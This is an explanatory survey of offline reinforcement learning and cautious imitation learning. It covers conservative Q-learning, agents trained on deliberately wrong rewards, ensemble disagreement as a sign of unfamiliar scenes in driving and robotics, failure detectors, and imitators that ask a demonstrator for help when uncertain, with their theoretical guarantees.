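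Estimates for recorded actions can therefore be too high. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, then with high probability the average Q over the learned policy's own actions is no higher than the policy's true value in any recorded state. A stricter version drops the term that raises recorded actions, which keeps every estimate below the true value but makes the estimates more pessimistic. On the hopping record where two ordinary networks' estimates were too high by 3.71 million, CQL's were too low by 43 and the stricter version's by 151.

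The proof that conservative Q-learning (CQL) underestimates values assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in each recorded state, because the formula divides by that chance. The proof also covers only some kinds of neural network, so for most practical systems the evidence of underestimation is experimental.

In the eight-action example, lowering the estimated value of each untried action by 2 cuts the chance of choosing an untried action from 75% to about 1%. But this penalty can also rule out better actions. If one of the untried actions were really worth 2, twice as much as the recorded action, its lowered estimate would beat the recorded action only about one time in six.

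### Why pessimism leads back to imitation

Kumar and colleagues also show that CQL amounts to choosing the policy with the highest value of

estimated return − α/(1 − γ) × average of D(s)

where D(s) is the sum over actions of π(a | s) × (π(a | s)/β(a | s) − 1). *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies this as the Pearson chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is zero only when the learned policy matches the recorded one exactly.

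For the driver who waited 90% of the time, D is 0.11 for a policy that always waits and 9 for one that always pulls out. For a policy that always does what the driver did once in a thousand times, D is 999. The reward has to make up for this penalty. If α is very large, no reward can offset it, and the best policy is to copy the recorded behavior.

The penalty also covers a gap in behaviour cloning, whose loss hardly punishes a little probability on something the demonstrator never does. D is infinite if the learned policy gives any probability to an action with no chance under the recorded policy, and small if the learned policy drops one of the demonstrator's rarer habits. (The KL penalties that developers use when training language models with rewards usually point in this direction too.)

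CQL can still do much better than cloning when the record is mixed. On data for a simulated running robot that combined random and expert behaviour, Kumar and colleagues report scores of 1.3 for cloning and 92.5 for CQL, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert level. CQL can use the reward to pick out the expert's actions, whereas a clone copies the mixture. Choosing only the expert's actions in a state gives a D of 1 if they are half of those recorded there, and 19 if they are one in twenty. This fits a finding in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* that CQL's performance fell as the share of random data grew.

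### Agents that did well on the wrong reward

If pessimism keeps an agent close to the recorded data, the reward may matter less than one would expect. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training about 16,000 agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards. They replaced the true reward with zero everywhere, random numbers, or its negative. The table gives scores on the same scale for the hopping robot with a pessimistic algorithm called ATAC.

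| | Record of medium quality | Record from many policies |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | 44.3 | 15.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| ATAC, true reward | 84.8 | 101.5 |
| ATAC, zero reward | 94.0 | 65.7 |
| ATAC, random reward | 92.3 | 77.2 |
| ATAC, negated reward | 91.5 | 48.1 |

On the medium-quality record, the agents with wrong rewards beat the one with the true reward. They also stayed upright longer, nearly always reaching the limit of 1,000 steps. The agent with the true reward lasted 808 steps on average, and the recorded robot lasted 457.

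Li and colleagues explain this with a small grid world that contains a key and some lava. The recording stopped whenever a run touched lava, but a run that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic agent gives a low value to any path that leads past the end of a recording, so it avoided the lava and went to the key even when the reward was zero everywhere. A clone failed in the same world because it copied recorded moves without regard to where they led.

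They call this tendency a survival instinct. In formal terms, a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately solves the problem

maximise the given reward, subject to never leaving the support of the data

Staying within the data produces good behaviour if longer runs are also better runs, as in the medium-quality hopping data, where runs end when the robot falls. It also works if all the data come from an optimal demonstrator, because the agent can then stay within the data only by doing what the demonstrator did.

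Without such conditions, the reward matters again. The data from many policies includes many ways of staying upright, some of them poor, and the wrong rewards lowered scores considerably. In a running task where every recorded run had the same length, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavioral clones. The algorithm also matters. On medium-quality data for a two-legged walker, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and between 1.2 and 14.5 with the wrong ones.

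The agents with wrong rewards also had help from the true reward. For each record and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings for the strength of pessimism and kept the one with the best true score, which someone who didn't know the true reward could not do.

The theory also predicts that an agent will stay safe if its training data contains only safe states and some policy can stay within them. Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from the data for 16 simulated driving and navigation tasks and trained ATAC on the rest. The trained agents stayed within the safety limit on nine of the tasks.

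This is partly encouraging for anyone who wants a cautious imitator. Uncertainty about untried actions made these agents stick to behavior found in the record, even when the reward pushed them to do badly. But if the record consists of reckless driving that never ended in a crash, pessimism gives the agent no reason to drive more carefully.

### States the record does not contain

CQL and BCQ deal with untried actions in known states. Kumar and colleagues point out that the Bellman update never uses the value of an unseen state, because the next state s′ also comes from the recorded data. CQL also applies its penalty only in recorded states.

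The training loss doesn't directly constrain Q at a dead traffic light, just as the cloning loss doesn't directly constrain a clone's probabilities there. Pessimism can stop an agent from steering towards unfamiliar states, but a power cut can still put it in one, where its value estimates may be too high, too low or about right.

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in practice. An offline agent can fail because its Q is wrong, because it turns a good Q into a poor policy (policy extraction), or because the policy generalises badly to the states it meets when deployed. To separate the first two causes, they independently varied the amount of data used to learn Q and the amount used to extract the policy. The experiments covered eight environments, three ways of learning values and three ways of extracting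 policies, in 15,488 runs.

The method for extracting a policy from the learned values often mattered more than the method for learning them. Advantage-weighted regression, a popular choice, clones the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high Q-values. DDPG+BC adjusts the policy's actions to raise their Q-values, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. It did as well or better in 15 of 16 comparisons. On one walking task, with the same value function, it scored 191 and the other method scored 99. Advantage-weighted regression can only reweight recorded actions, so it makes limited use of the learned Q-values.

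For the third cause, Park and colleagues compared each agent's actions with those of a near-optimal expert in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data of the same kind, and the states the agent reached when it ran. They then let the agents keep learning by trial and error in six tasks. In many of these, performance improved while the error fell only in the states the agent reached and stayed flat on the training and held-out data. The error in the states the agent reached was also the best predictor of performance. The agents had apparently learned about as much as they could about the recorded states, and their behaviour elsewhere held them back.

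The remedies Park and colleagues suggest go against the pessimistic approach. One is to collect data that cover more states, even if the recorded actions get noisier. Another is to adjust each action while the agent is running, using the slope of Q:

a ← a + β × (slope of Q at s, a)

where β is a small step size. This improved performance in many tasks, which suggests that Q often generalises better than the policy does. But it means trusting Q in states where nobody has checked it, and the tests were standard benchmarks in which a mistake costs only points.

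Li and colleagues found that diverse data can hurt, while Park and colleagues recommend more coverage. These findings are compatible because Park and colleagues' agents had the right reward. Broader data give an agent more ways to earn reward, including more harmful ways if the reward is wrong. Designers should therefore want broad data if they trust the reward, but they have a reason to keep the data narrow and good if they don't.

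### Averaging over possible worlds

Pessimism can also make an agent miss better actions. Suppose a slot machine has two arms and every recorded player pulled the left one, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will pull the left arm forever. If the right arm's chance of paying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent that knew which arm was better would win 62.5% of the time on average, instead of 50%. Trying the right arm a few times would risk little and help the agent find out which is better.

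Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, use a similar example to argue for averaging. Their agent, NEUBAY, learns an ensemble of 100 world models, each of which predicts the next state and the reward. If J(π, m) is the return of policy π in world m, the two approaches are

pessimistic: choose π to maximise the lowest J(π, m) over the plausible worlds m

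Bayesian: choose π to maximise the average J(π, m) over the plausible worlds m

NEUBAY's policy has a memory, so it can try something, see which kind of world it is in, and adapt.

Removing the penalty brings back overestimation. NEUBAY limits it by simulating long runs in a world model. After H simulated steps, the target is the sum of the discounted predicted rewards plus γ^H × Q at the last state. With γ = 0.99, Q has a weight of 0.99 after one step, 0.37 after 100 and less than 0.01 after 500, so an inflated Q distorts the target less as the run gets longer. But the world model's own errors can build up over a long run, so NEUBAY ends the run when the predictions of its 100 models differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. It therefore uses uncertainty to decide how long a run should be instead of penalizing unfamiliar actions.

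The long runs were essential. When Ni and colleagues lowered the limit on disagreement so that the most uncertain tenth of the recorded steps would exceed it, the average score on 12 standard movement tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

NEUBAY had the best average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and three of those wins were statistically significant. On the 12 movement tasks, the best pessimistic method averaged 83.6. The gap between NEUBAY and the pessimistic methods was much larger on a set of maze tasks, where NEUBAY scored 28.8 and the best pessimistic method that also used a world model scored 64.9.

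NEUBAY's performance clearly depended on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour and on 5 of 7 with medium-quality behaviour and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with medium-quality behaviour and narrow coverage. This makes sense because poor data leave more room for improvement, and narrow data give the world models little to learn from.

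Recordings of one careful driver would be good but narrow, which is close to the worst case for an agent that averages over imagined worlds. An untried manoeuvre in traffic can kill someone, a far greater risk than wasting one pull on a slot machine's unknown arm. The agent will avoid the manoeuvre only if enough of its imagined worlds contain the crash, and a record without crashes may not lead it to imagine enough such worlds. Even without such dangers, pessimism can help when the data are narrow. NEUBAY scored 54.2 on the medium-quality hopping record, where Li and colleagues' agents had done well with the wrong rewards, and adding a penalty for uncertainty raised its score to 105.8.

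## Disagreement among imitators as a sign of an unfamiliar scene (2020 onward)

A driving program trained on recordings from a town without roundabouts has no examples of how to drive through one. Filos, Tigas and colleagues tested several such programs in a simulator in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (2020). One that planned with a single imitator completed 20% of its roundabout runs without an infraction. Another, which used several imitators trained on the same kind of recordings and scored each possible route by the lowest likelihood any of them gave it, completed 42%.

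Filos and colleagues' method, robust imitative planning, uses disagreement between imitators to choose a route and to flag unfamiliar scenes.

### How the planner works

Each imitator predicts a plan y, the series of positions the car will pass through over the next few seconds. A neural network predicts the first position as a normal distribution, then the second given the first, and so on. Multiplying these densities gives q(y | x), the likelihood that the demonstrator would follow plan y in scene x. A conventional controller turns the chosen plan into steering and braking.

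The method has three steps:

1. Train K networks, each with different random starting weights and a different random resample of the recordings.
2. In each scene, search for the plan that maximises combine(log q₁, …, log q_K) + log p(goal | y). The last term favours plans that end near the destination.
3. Calculate the variance of log q₁, …, log q_K for the chosen plan. A high variance suggests that the scene is new.

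Variance among the networks' outputs can warn of an unfamiliar scene because training forces the networks to agree only on scenes like those in the recordings. If the recordings include no dead traffic lights, the networks may disagree about what to do at one.

### The highest, average or lowest score

The "combine" function can take the highest, average or lowest of the scores, and this choice largely decides whether the planner is permissive or cautious. Suppose only two plans reach the destination, and three models give them these probabilities:

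| | Harmful plan | Careful plan | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | |
| Model 2 | 0.001 | 0.05 | |
| Model 3 | 0.001 | 0.05 | |
| Highest | 0.3 | 0.1 | harmful |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.10 | 0.067 | harmful |
| Geometric mean | 0.007 | 0.063 | careful |
| Lowest | 0.001 | 0.05 | careful |

The variance of the log-probabilities is 7.2 for the harmful plan and 0.1 for the careful one, so a threshold between these values would also flag the harmful plan.

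Filos and colleagues call their middle rule "model averaging" and present it as the Bayesian choice, but what it averages is logarithms. With equal weights, the two kinds of average are:

their rule: (log q₁ + log q₂ + log q₃) / 3

ordinary Bayesian average: log [(q₁ + q₂ + q₃) / 3]

Their rule ranks plans by the geometric mean of the models' scores, while an ordinary Bayesian average ranks them by the arithmetic mean. If models 2 and 3 gave the harmful plan 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the arithmetic mean would stay at 0.10, but the geometric mean would drop to 0.0003. One very low score can therefore be almost enough to reject a plan under their rule, whereas the ordinary average can keep a harmful plan in contention because of one high score, however low the others are.

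This veto weakens as the ensemble grows. If one model gives a plan a probability a thousand times lower than the others do, the geometric mean falls by a factor of 10 with three models but only by a factor of 2 with ten. The minimum falls by a factor of a thousand in both cases. (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's later imitator also takes a minimum over models, and it comes with a formal guarantee.)

Cautious rules can also reject correct plans. Suppose model 1 is the only one that has learned how the demonstrator gets around a broken-down car. The probabilities could be the same as in the table, but the plan with 0.3 would now be correct, and both cautious rules would reject it. Filos and colleagues mention softer versions of the minimum for ensembles that contain a needlessly pessimistic model.

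### Real streets and simulated roundabouts

The first test used nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving in Boston and Singapore. Each planner produced a single plan, and Filos and colleagues measured how far it was from the path the vehicle took. The table gives errors in metres, either averaged over the plan or measured at its last position.

| | Boston, average | Boston, last position | Singapore, last position |
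|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitator | 3.64 | 8.22 | 8.91 |
| Highest score | 3.53 | 7.92 | 8.39 |
| Average log score | 3.39 | 7.62 | 8.19 |
| Lowest score | 3.29 | 7.45 | 8.09 |

The error shrank as the rule became more cautious. But Filos and colleagues had to use the data split of an existing competition, so the test scenes, though new to the planners, were not necessarily unusual.

They therefore built a benchmark, CARNOVEL, in the CARLA simulator. The simulator's autopilot provided demonstrations in one town, and the imitators then drove 27 routes with features the town lacked, ten times each. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the destination without an infraction.

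| | Abnormal turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitator | 74.3 | 47.1 | 70.0 | 20.0 |
| Highest score | 68.6 | 50.9 | 75.0 | 6.0 |
| Average log score | 84.3 | 64.5 | 97.5 | 38.0 |
| Lowest score | 87.1 | 62.7 | 87.5 | 42.0 |

The last three rows differ only in the combining rule. At roundabouts, taking the highest score made an ensemble worse than a single imitator, because the planner could pick a plan that just one network had scored too highly. The two cautious rules beat the single imitator everywhere, and the differences between these two rules are within the margin of error.

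Another program in the comparison had direct access to the simulator's record of the roads and traffic. It scored 65.5% in the busy town but completed no roundabout runs, so a perfect view of the scene didn't make up for the missing demonstrations.

Even the best rule failed on 58% of the roundabout runs. A cautious rule helps the planner choose between plans but never makes it stop, because the planner always drives the plan with the best score, however bad that score is. Filos and colleagues also built a version that requests help from a human driver when the variance is high.

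To test whether the variance could predict crashes, they collected 50 crashes for each method and measured its uncertainty four seconds before each one. They report that the variance was a useful warning, while the likelihood from a single imitator was not. They show this in a plot but don't give detection or false-alarm rates. A sample of crashes also can't show how often the variance rises before a junction where nothing goes wrong.

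### New cities that raised no alarm

A larger test gave much worse results. *Shifts* (2021), a collection of datasets for studying unfamiliar inputs, includes 600,000 real driving scenes. The researchers adapted robust imitative planning to predict the paths of vehicles and trained it on scenes from dry days in Moscow. They then tested whether the model's uncertainty could distinguish such scenes from those in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with rain or snow.

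The usual measure of how well uncertainty scores identify unfamiliar scenes is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. One version of the method scored 52.8% with a single model and 52.1% with five. The five-model version's average error was 26% larger in the unfamiliar scenes, but its uncertainty scores were barely better than guessing at identifying them.

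Not every scene in a new city is unfamiliar, and a straight road in Ann Arbor may look much like one in Moscow. But De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, found a stronger signal in the same dataset, reaching an AUC of 71.0% without an ensemble. They trained an extra network to predict the second half of a vehicle's recent path from the first half. Their score is the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction error is to changes in the network's last layer. The error itself was barely better than chance as a score, with an AUC of 51%.

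Ensembles did better on weather forecasting, another part of *Shifts*. Disagreement between tree-based models detected unfamiliar data with an AUC of about 84%, compared with 67% for the overall spread of the averaged prediction. But the overall spread was slightly better at finding the forecasts that were wrong, because unfamiliar cases can be easy to forecast and chance variation in the weather can make even familiar ones hard.

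### A more faithful average can do worse

An ensemble only approximates a full Bayesian average, and even a more faithful average can be less accurate than a single network on unfamiliar inputs. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) reports an early test on images using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very computationally demanding method that samples networks in close proportion to their Bayesian plausibility. On ordinary photos, the Bayesian average was more than five percentage points more accurate than a single network with standard training. On heavily pixelated photos, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the single network.

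Their explanation starts with dead pixels, such as the corner pixels in a standard collection of handwritten digits, which are always black and stored as zero. The network multiplies each corner pixel by a weight, but the result is zero whatever the weight, so the training images provide no information about the weight. The Bayesian average therefore includes every value that the prior allows. If noise lights up a corner pixel in a test image, the sampled networks multiply it by random weights, and the result disturbs the rest of the computation.

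Standard training, by contrast, penalises large weights, which pushes the unused weights towards zero, so the network ignores the corners even when they light up. Izmailov and colleagues show that the Bayesian average has the same problem whenever the training inputs have a linear dependency, where some weighted sum of the input values is the same for every training input. Ensembles of ten networks with standard training usually held up better than the Bayesian average. On one set of foggy digits, the ensemble was right more than 90% of the time, while one version of the Bayesian average did no better than guessing.

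These results concern accuracy, and a network that guesses may still spread its probabilities widely enough to serve as a warning. The results also suggest a weakness in ordinary ensembles. If training pushes the unused weights towards zero in all ten networks, all ten will ignore a lit corner. This helps if the light is noise, but if it is a warning lamp that the demonstrator would have obeyed, the networks will agree on the wrong action.

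### Errors that disagreement cannot show

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of a model's ignorance disagreement can reveal. They used language models and split the part of the log loss that a better model could remove:

average loss of the members − lowest possible loss = visible part + invisible part

visible part = average loss of the members − loss of the ensemble

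invisible part = loss of the ensemble − lowest possible loss

Here the ensemble's prediction is the geometric mean of its members' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. The visible part is the average KL divergence from the ensemble's prediction to its members' predictions, which is zero if all members agree.

For example, suppose a demonstrator always stops at dead traffic lights, so the lowest possible loss is zero. Two imitators assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 to stopping, for an average loss of 0.57. The ensemble assigns stopping a probability of 0.62, for a loss of 0.48. Disagreement captures the difference, 0.09, or about 16% of the error. If both imitators had assigned stopping a probability of 0.6, their average loss would have been 0.51, and disagreement would have captured none of it.

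Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that both parts shrink as models grow, roughly in proportion to a power of the number of parameters N:

visible part ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

invisible part ∝ N^(−α), with α between about 0.17 and 0.33

For pairs of models from the Qwen family, γ was 0.118 and α was 0.276. At these values, a tenfold increase in size reduces the visible part of the error by 24% and the invisible part by 47%. Larger models therefore disagree less, but their disagreement reveals a larger share of their error. If it revealed 10% of the error in the smaller models, it would reveal about 14% in the larger ones.

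That share depends on an estimate of the lowest possible loss, which nobody can measure directly. The fitted law for the visible part doesn't depend on that estimate. More training data had little effect on disagreement after an early phase, and longer preceding text also had little effect.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested the models on music notation, chemical formulas written as text, chess games and computer-checkable proofs, which are closer to unfamiliar scenes than ordinary web text is. Disagreement was higher on this specialised material, in some cases several times higher, but it still fell as model size increased. An alarm threshold that suits a small model would therefore be too high for a large one.

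They also measured how far each model's predictions on individual passages of ordinary text were from those of a much stronger model. Among the larger public models, disagreement identified the passages with the biggest gaps better than the spread of a single model's predictions did. This supports using disagreement to rank inputs, even though it misses part of the error.

The members of an ensemble may agree even when they all lack relevant information. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026) makes this point about a driving program whose ensemble predicts what the car will observe next. If a vehicle is hidden behind a lorry and the visible traffic is simple, all the members may make the same prediction.

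### The cost of shared training

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so engineers often train one model part of the way and then branch it into several copies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement this loses compared with fully separate training:

share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Sharing the first tenth of training reduces disagreement between the copies by about 31%, and sharing the first half reduces it by about 63%. If the copies separate only for the last tenth, the formula gives a reduction of 82%. The copies saw the same remaining data in different orders, but they had already learned much of the same behaviour before they separated.

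LoRA, which takes less compute than full training, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA copies of a late checkpoint disagreed two to four times less than its fully trained copies. Rewarding ensemble members for disagreeing didn't solve the problem either, because it made each member worse by almost as much as the ensemble gained.

### Failure detectors for robots

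Training several robot policies independently is often too expensive as well. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one pre-trained policy twice on the same data in different random orders. If the language-model results also hold for robots, these copies disagree less than independently trained policies would.

Such policies turn random numbers into a series of movements by changing the numbers in small steps. At each step, a network calculates a velocity, the direction and speed at which the numbers should change. Römer and colleagues run both copies on the same intermediate numbers and add up the squared differences between their velocities, with more weight on later steps. They prove that, under certain conditions, an exact version of this sum equals the KL divergence between the two policies.

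Detectors of this type raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which engineers can set without any examples of failure. Suppose a robot completes 19 successful runs, and the engineer sets the threshold at the highest score in any of them. If the next successful run is of the same kind, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most one in 20. This method is called conformal calibration.

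Römer and colleagues tested their detector in simulations and on a real robot arm, with changes such as fruit in the background. It falsely flagged 19% of successful runs. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures it classified correctly, was 72%, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures. Two detectors that looked only for unfamiliar observations falsely flagged 42% and 46% of successful runs. The robot could often work normally with fruit in view, and the two copies then tended to agree about what to do. On the real robot, using four copies instead of two raised balanced accuracy from 73% to 78%.

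Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) put disagreement to a harder test on surgical robots. Their paper, *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, compared detectors on 320 failed and 80 successful runs of tasks such as picking up a needle. Their own detector learns from successful demonstrations to predict what the camera will show shortly after a given movement, and raises an alarm when the real image doesn't match. They tested it with a camera on the robot's wrist and with a fixed one.

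| | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among three policies | 32.2% | 2.5% |
| Unfamiliar images, wrist camera | 61.9% | 2.5% |
| Huang and colleagues' detector, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% |
| Huang and colleagues' detector, fixed camera | 46.2% | 0% |

Disagreement among the three policies detected 19 of 20 dropped needles. In the same task, it detected none of 20 failures when simulated blood covered the camera. It detected two of 20 when the needle started in an unfamiliar position, while the best detector found all 20. This last result would occur if all three policies reached for the wrong place in the same way.

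Römer and colleagues found that disagreement worked better than a detector for unfamiliar observations, while Huang and colleagues found the opposite. The two studies differed in their policies, measures of disagreement, and failures. Huang and colleagues caused many of the failures in their study by interfering with the robot's movements or with the objects, for example by making the needle slip. Such interference can spoil a run without making the policies disagree.

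The promised false-alarm rate also depends on new successful runs looking like the old ones. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested detectors on real robots handling towels, with changes such as a crumpled towel or one of a new colour. Even the best detectors averaged only about 74% balanced accuracy. When thresholds were set in familiar scenes, most detectors did worse in the changed ones and at times flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable. Recalibrating in the new scene helps, but it requires successful runs there, which a robot facing something for the first time doesn't have.

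### Measuring familiarity with one policy

A detector can also measure how close a scene is to the demonstrations, which doesn't require training a second policy. In *SAFARI* (2020), Di Palo and Johns built a robot that predicts the states it is heading for and stops if they look unfamiliar.

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) scores how unfamiliar a scene is by comparing a policy's internal representation of it with its representations of the training demonstrations. The score is close to 0 near a demonstration and close to 1 far from all of them. For example, if there were only one training example and its similarity to the new scene were 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score would be about 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The score worked about as well as disagreement between two policies for ranking tasks by failure rate and choosing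 which demonstrations to collect next, and it was up to 50 times faster to calculate.

A distance score can also miss an unfamiliar scene, because a network may represent a dead traffic light almost exactly as it represents a working one. The score would then be low even if the demonstrator would act very differently at the two lights. Keller and colleagues also found that the standard benchmark mainly rewards a detector for recognising which tasks have few demonstrations. The benchmark is less informative about which attempts at a given task will fail, because the same starting position can lead to success on one attempt and failure on the next.

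The value of an alarm depends on how often the robot fails, whatever the score measures. Suppose a robot fails on 10 of 100 runs, and its detector has the rates that Römer and colleagues found. The detector would raise about 23 alarms, 6 for real failures and 17 for runs that would have succeeded. A person who had to answer every alarm would do so unnecessarily nearly three quarters of the time, and would get no alarm for the other 4 failures.

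## Imitators that ask the demonstrator when uncertain (2021 onward)

Engineers built imitators that ask the demonstrator for help years before anyone proved guarantees about them. Most of these systems modify DAgger, which asks the demonstrator about every situation the imitator reaches. The modified versions ask only when some measure of uncertainty or risk exceeds a threshold.

Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a second network to predict when the imitator's steering would differ from the demonstrator's by more than a set amount. The demonstrator took over in those cases. Their method, SafeDAgger, needed far fewer answers from the demonstrator than DAgger did in a racing simulator. But it compared only steering angles, not braking, so it would not have detected an imitator failing to stop at a dead traffic light.

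Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, added disagreement within an ensemble as another reason to hand control to the demonstrator. They argue that careful demonstrators avoid danger, so an unfamiliar state is more likely to be near it, where small errors matter more. For the same loss of safety during training, a rule based only on disagreement produced a better imitator than a rule based only on the difference from the demonstrator's action.

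Each handover also takes up the person's time. Suppose switching control takes 30 seconds in either direction and each action takes one second. Ten interventions of two actions each then take 620 seconds, while two interventions of ten actions each take 140. In *LazyDAgger*, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) therefore let the person keep control until the imitator's error falls below a second, lower threshold. They assume the robot can pause while it waits, which is reasonable for smoothing fabric but not for driving in traffic.

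Disagreement can also miss familiar situations that need precision, such as bringing a fork to someone's mouth. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore also estimates the chance that the robot will fail its task. The designer chooses how often the robot should ask, for example at 1% of steps, and the program sets each threshold so that 1% of past states exceed it. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also calibrates a threshold to a chosen rate of asking. As with the failure detectors for robots, the chosen rate holds only while new states resemble the old ones.

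None of these rules limits what an imitator does while it stays below the threshold.

### Acting only as far as the models agree

Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that does come with such a limit, in work they first released in 2021. It keeps a list of possible policies for the demonstrator, called models here, and chooses each action as follows:

1. Give each model π a weight proportional to w(π) × the probability π gave to everything the demonstrator did when asked. Here w(π) is the model's prior weight, which the designers set before any data arrive. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.
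2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The designers choose α, a number between 0 and 1.
3. For each action, take the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
4. Act with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose the action with the leftover probability, θ.

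Filos and colleagues' planner also used the lowest score among several models, but it always followed the plan that scored best. The imitator here asks for help when its models disagree. For example, the two rules that fit every recording of working traffic lights give opposite answers at a dead one. The lowest probability is then 0 for both stopping and going, so the imitator is certain to ask.

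*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had applied the same idea to an agent that seeks reward. That agent picks the policy with the best worst-case reward across its most plausible models of the world, and sometimes defers to a mentor. The newer imitator needs no model of the world, because it only has to predict the demonstrator.

### One step with two models

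Suppose two models remain, and α is 0.1. At a dead light they give these probabilities:

| | Stop | Creep forward | Full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (weight 0.6) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Model B (weight 0.4) | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Lowest | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator would act on the weighted average and cross at full speed with probability 0.12. The pessimistic imitator stops with probability 0.50, creeps with probability 0.10 and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.40. If model A is correct, then after including the demonstrator's answers, the car stops with probability 0.86, creeps with probability 0.14 and never crosses at full speed.

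Each answer changes the weights. If the demonstrator stops, A's weight rises to 0.73 and B's falls to 0.27. After four such answers B's weight is 0.06, which is below α, so the imitator drops B. Only A is left, so there can be no disagreement between models, and the imitator no longer asks at dead lights.

This could go badly wrong if the imitator dropped the correct model. Suppose A is correct, but the demonstrator creeps forward the first four times the imitator asks, which has a one in 10,000 chance of happening. A's weight falls to 0.09 and the imitator drops it. From then on, the imitator follows B, crosses at full speed at 30% of dead lights and never asks about them again.

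A smaller α makes this less likely. With α = 0.01, the demonstrator would have to creep eight times in a row, a chance of one in 100 million. But if the demonstrator stops every time, the imitator needs eight answers instead of four to rule out B. With a 40% chance of asking at each dead light, that takes about 20 dead lights instead of 10.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the correct model, the one that matches the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues prove that

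chance that the correct model always stays in the top set ≥ 1 − α/w

In the example, with A correct, α/w is 0.1/0.6, so the chance of ever dropping A is at most 17%.

They also limit how much the imitator asks. If θₜ is its chance of asking at step t, then

expected value of (θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …) ≤ s, where s = (number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³

Because the sum is finite even over an endless run, the chance of asking must shrink towards zero, but the total number of requests can still be infinite. If θₜ were 1/√t, for instance, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would ask about 200 times in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 times in the first million.

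The limit is very loose. In the example, s is 156,000, so the limit would allow the imitator to ask with probability 0.4 at 2.4 million dead lights, although it usually needs about ten.

The result that matters most for safety concerns events the demonstrator would be unlikely to cause. As long as the correct model is in the top set, the imitator's own probability for an action can't exceed the demonstrator's. Asking adds at most θ times the demonstrator's probability, so

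imitator's total probability for an action ≤ (1 + θ) × demonstrator's probability

In the example, creeping forward reaches this limit exactly, at 1.4 × 0.10 = 0.14. The factors multiply over a run, so after ten dead lights with θ = 0.4 at each, any given course of events is at most 1.4¹⁰ (about 29) times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator driving.

The theorem for whole runs is much weaker, because the amount of asking is limited only on average, and a rare disaster might occur in just those runs where the imitator asks unusually often. Let p be the chance that the imitator causes some bad event within t steps while the correct model stays in the top set, and let p_d be the demonstrator's chance of causing it. The proof shows that

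p × exp(−(t² × s/p)^(1/3)) ≤ p_d

This forces p towards zero as p_d shrinks, but extremely slowly. With s = 156,000, the theorem guarantees that p stays below 1% over 100 steps only if p_d is below about 10⁻²³⁴⁰. But if the demonstrator has no chance of causing an event, the theorem guarantees that p is exactly zero.

Earlier theory, including the bounds for drift, usually assumed a limit on how bad any single step could be. Cohen and colleagues don't need this assumption. They point out that people keep devastating events very unlikely, so a rise in probability from one in a billion to 1% should worry us far more than a rise from 1% to 2%.

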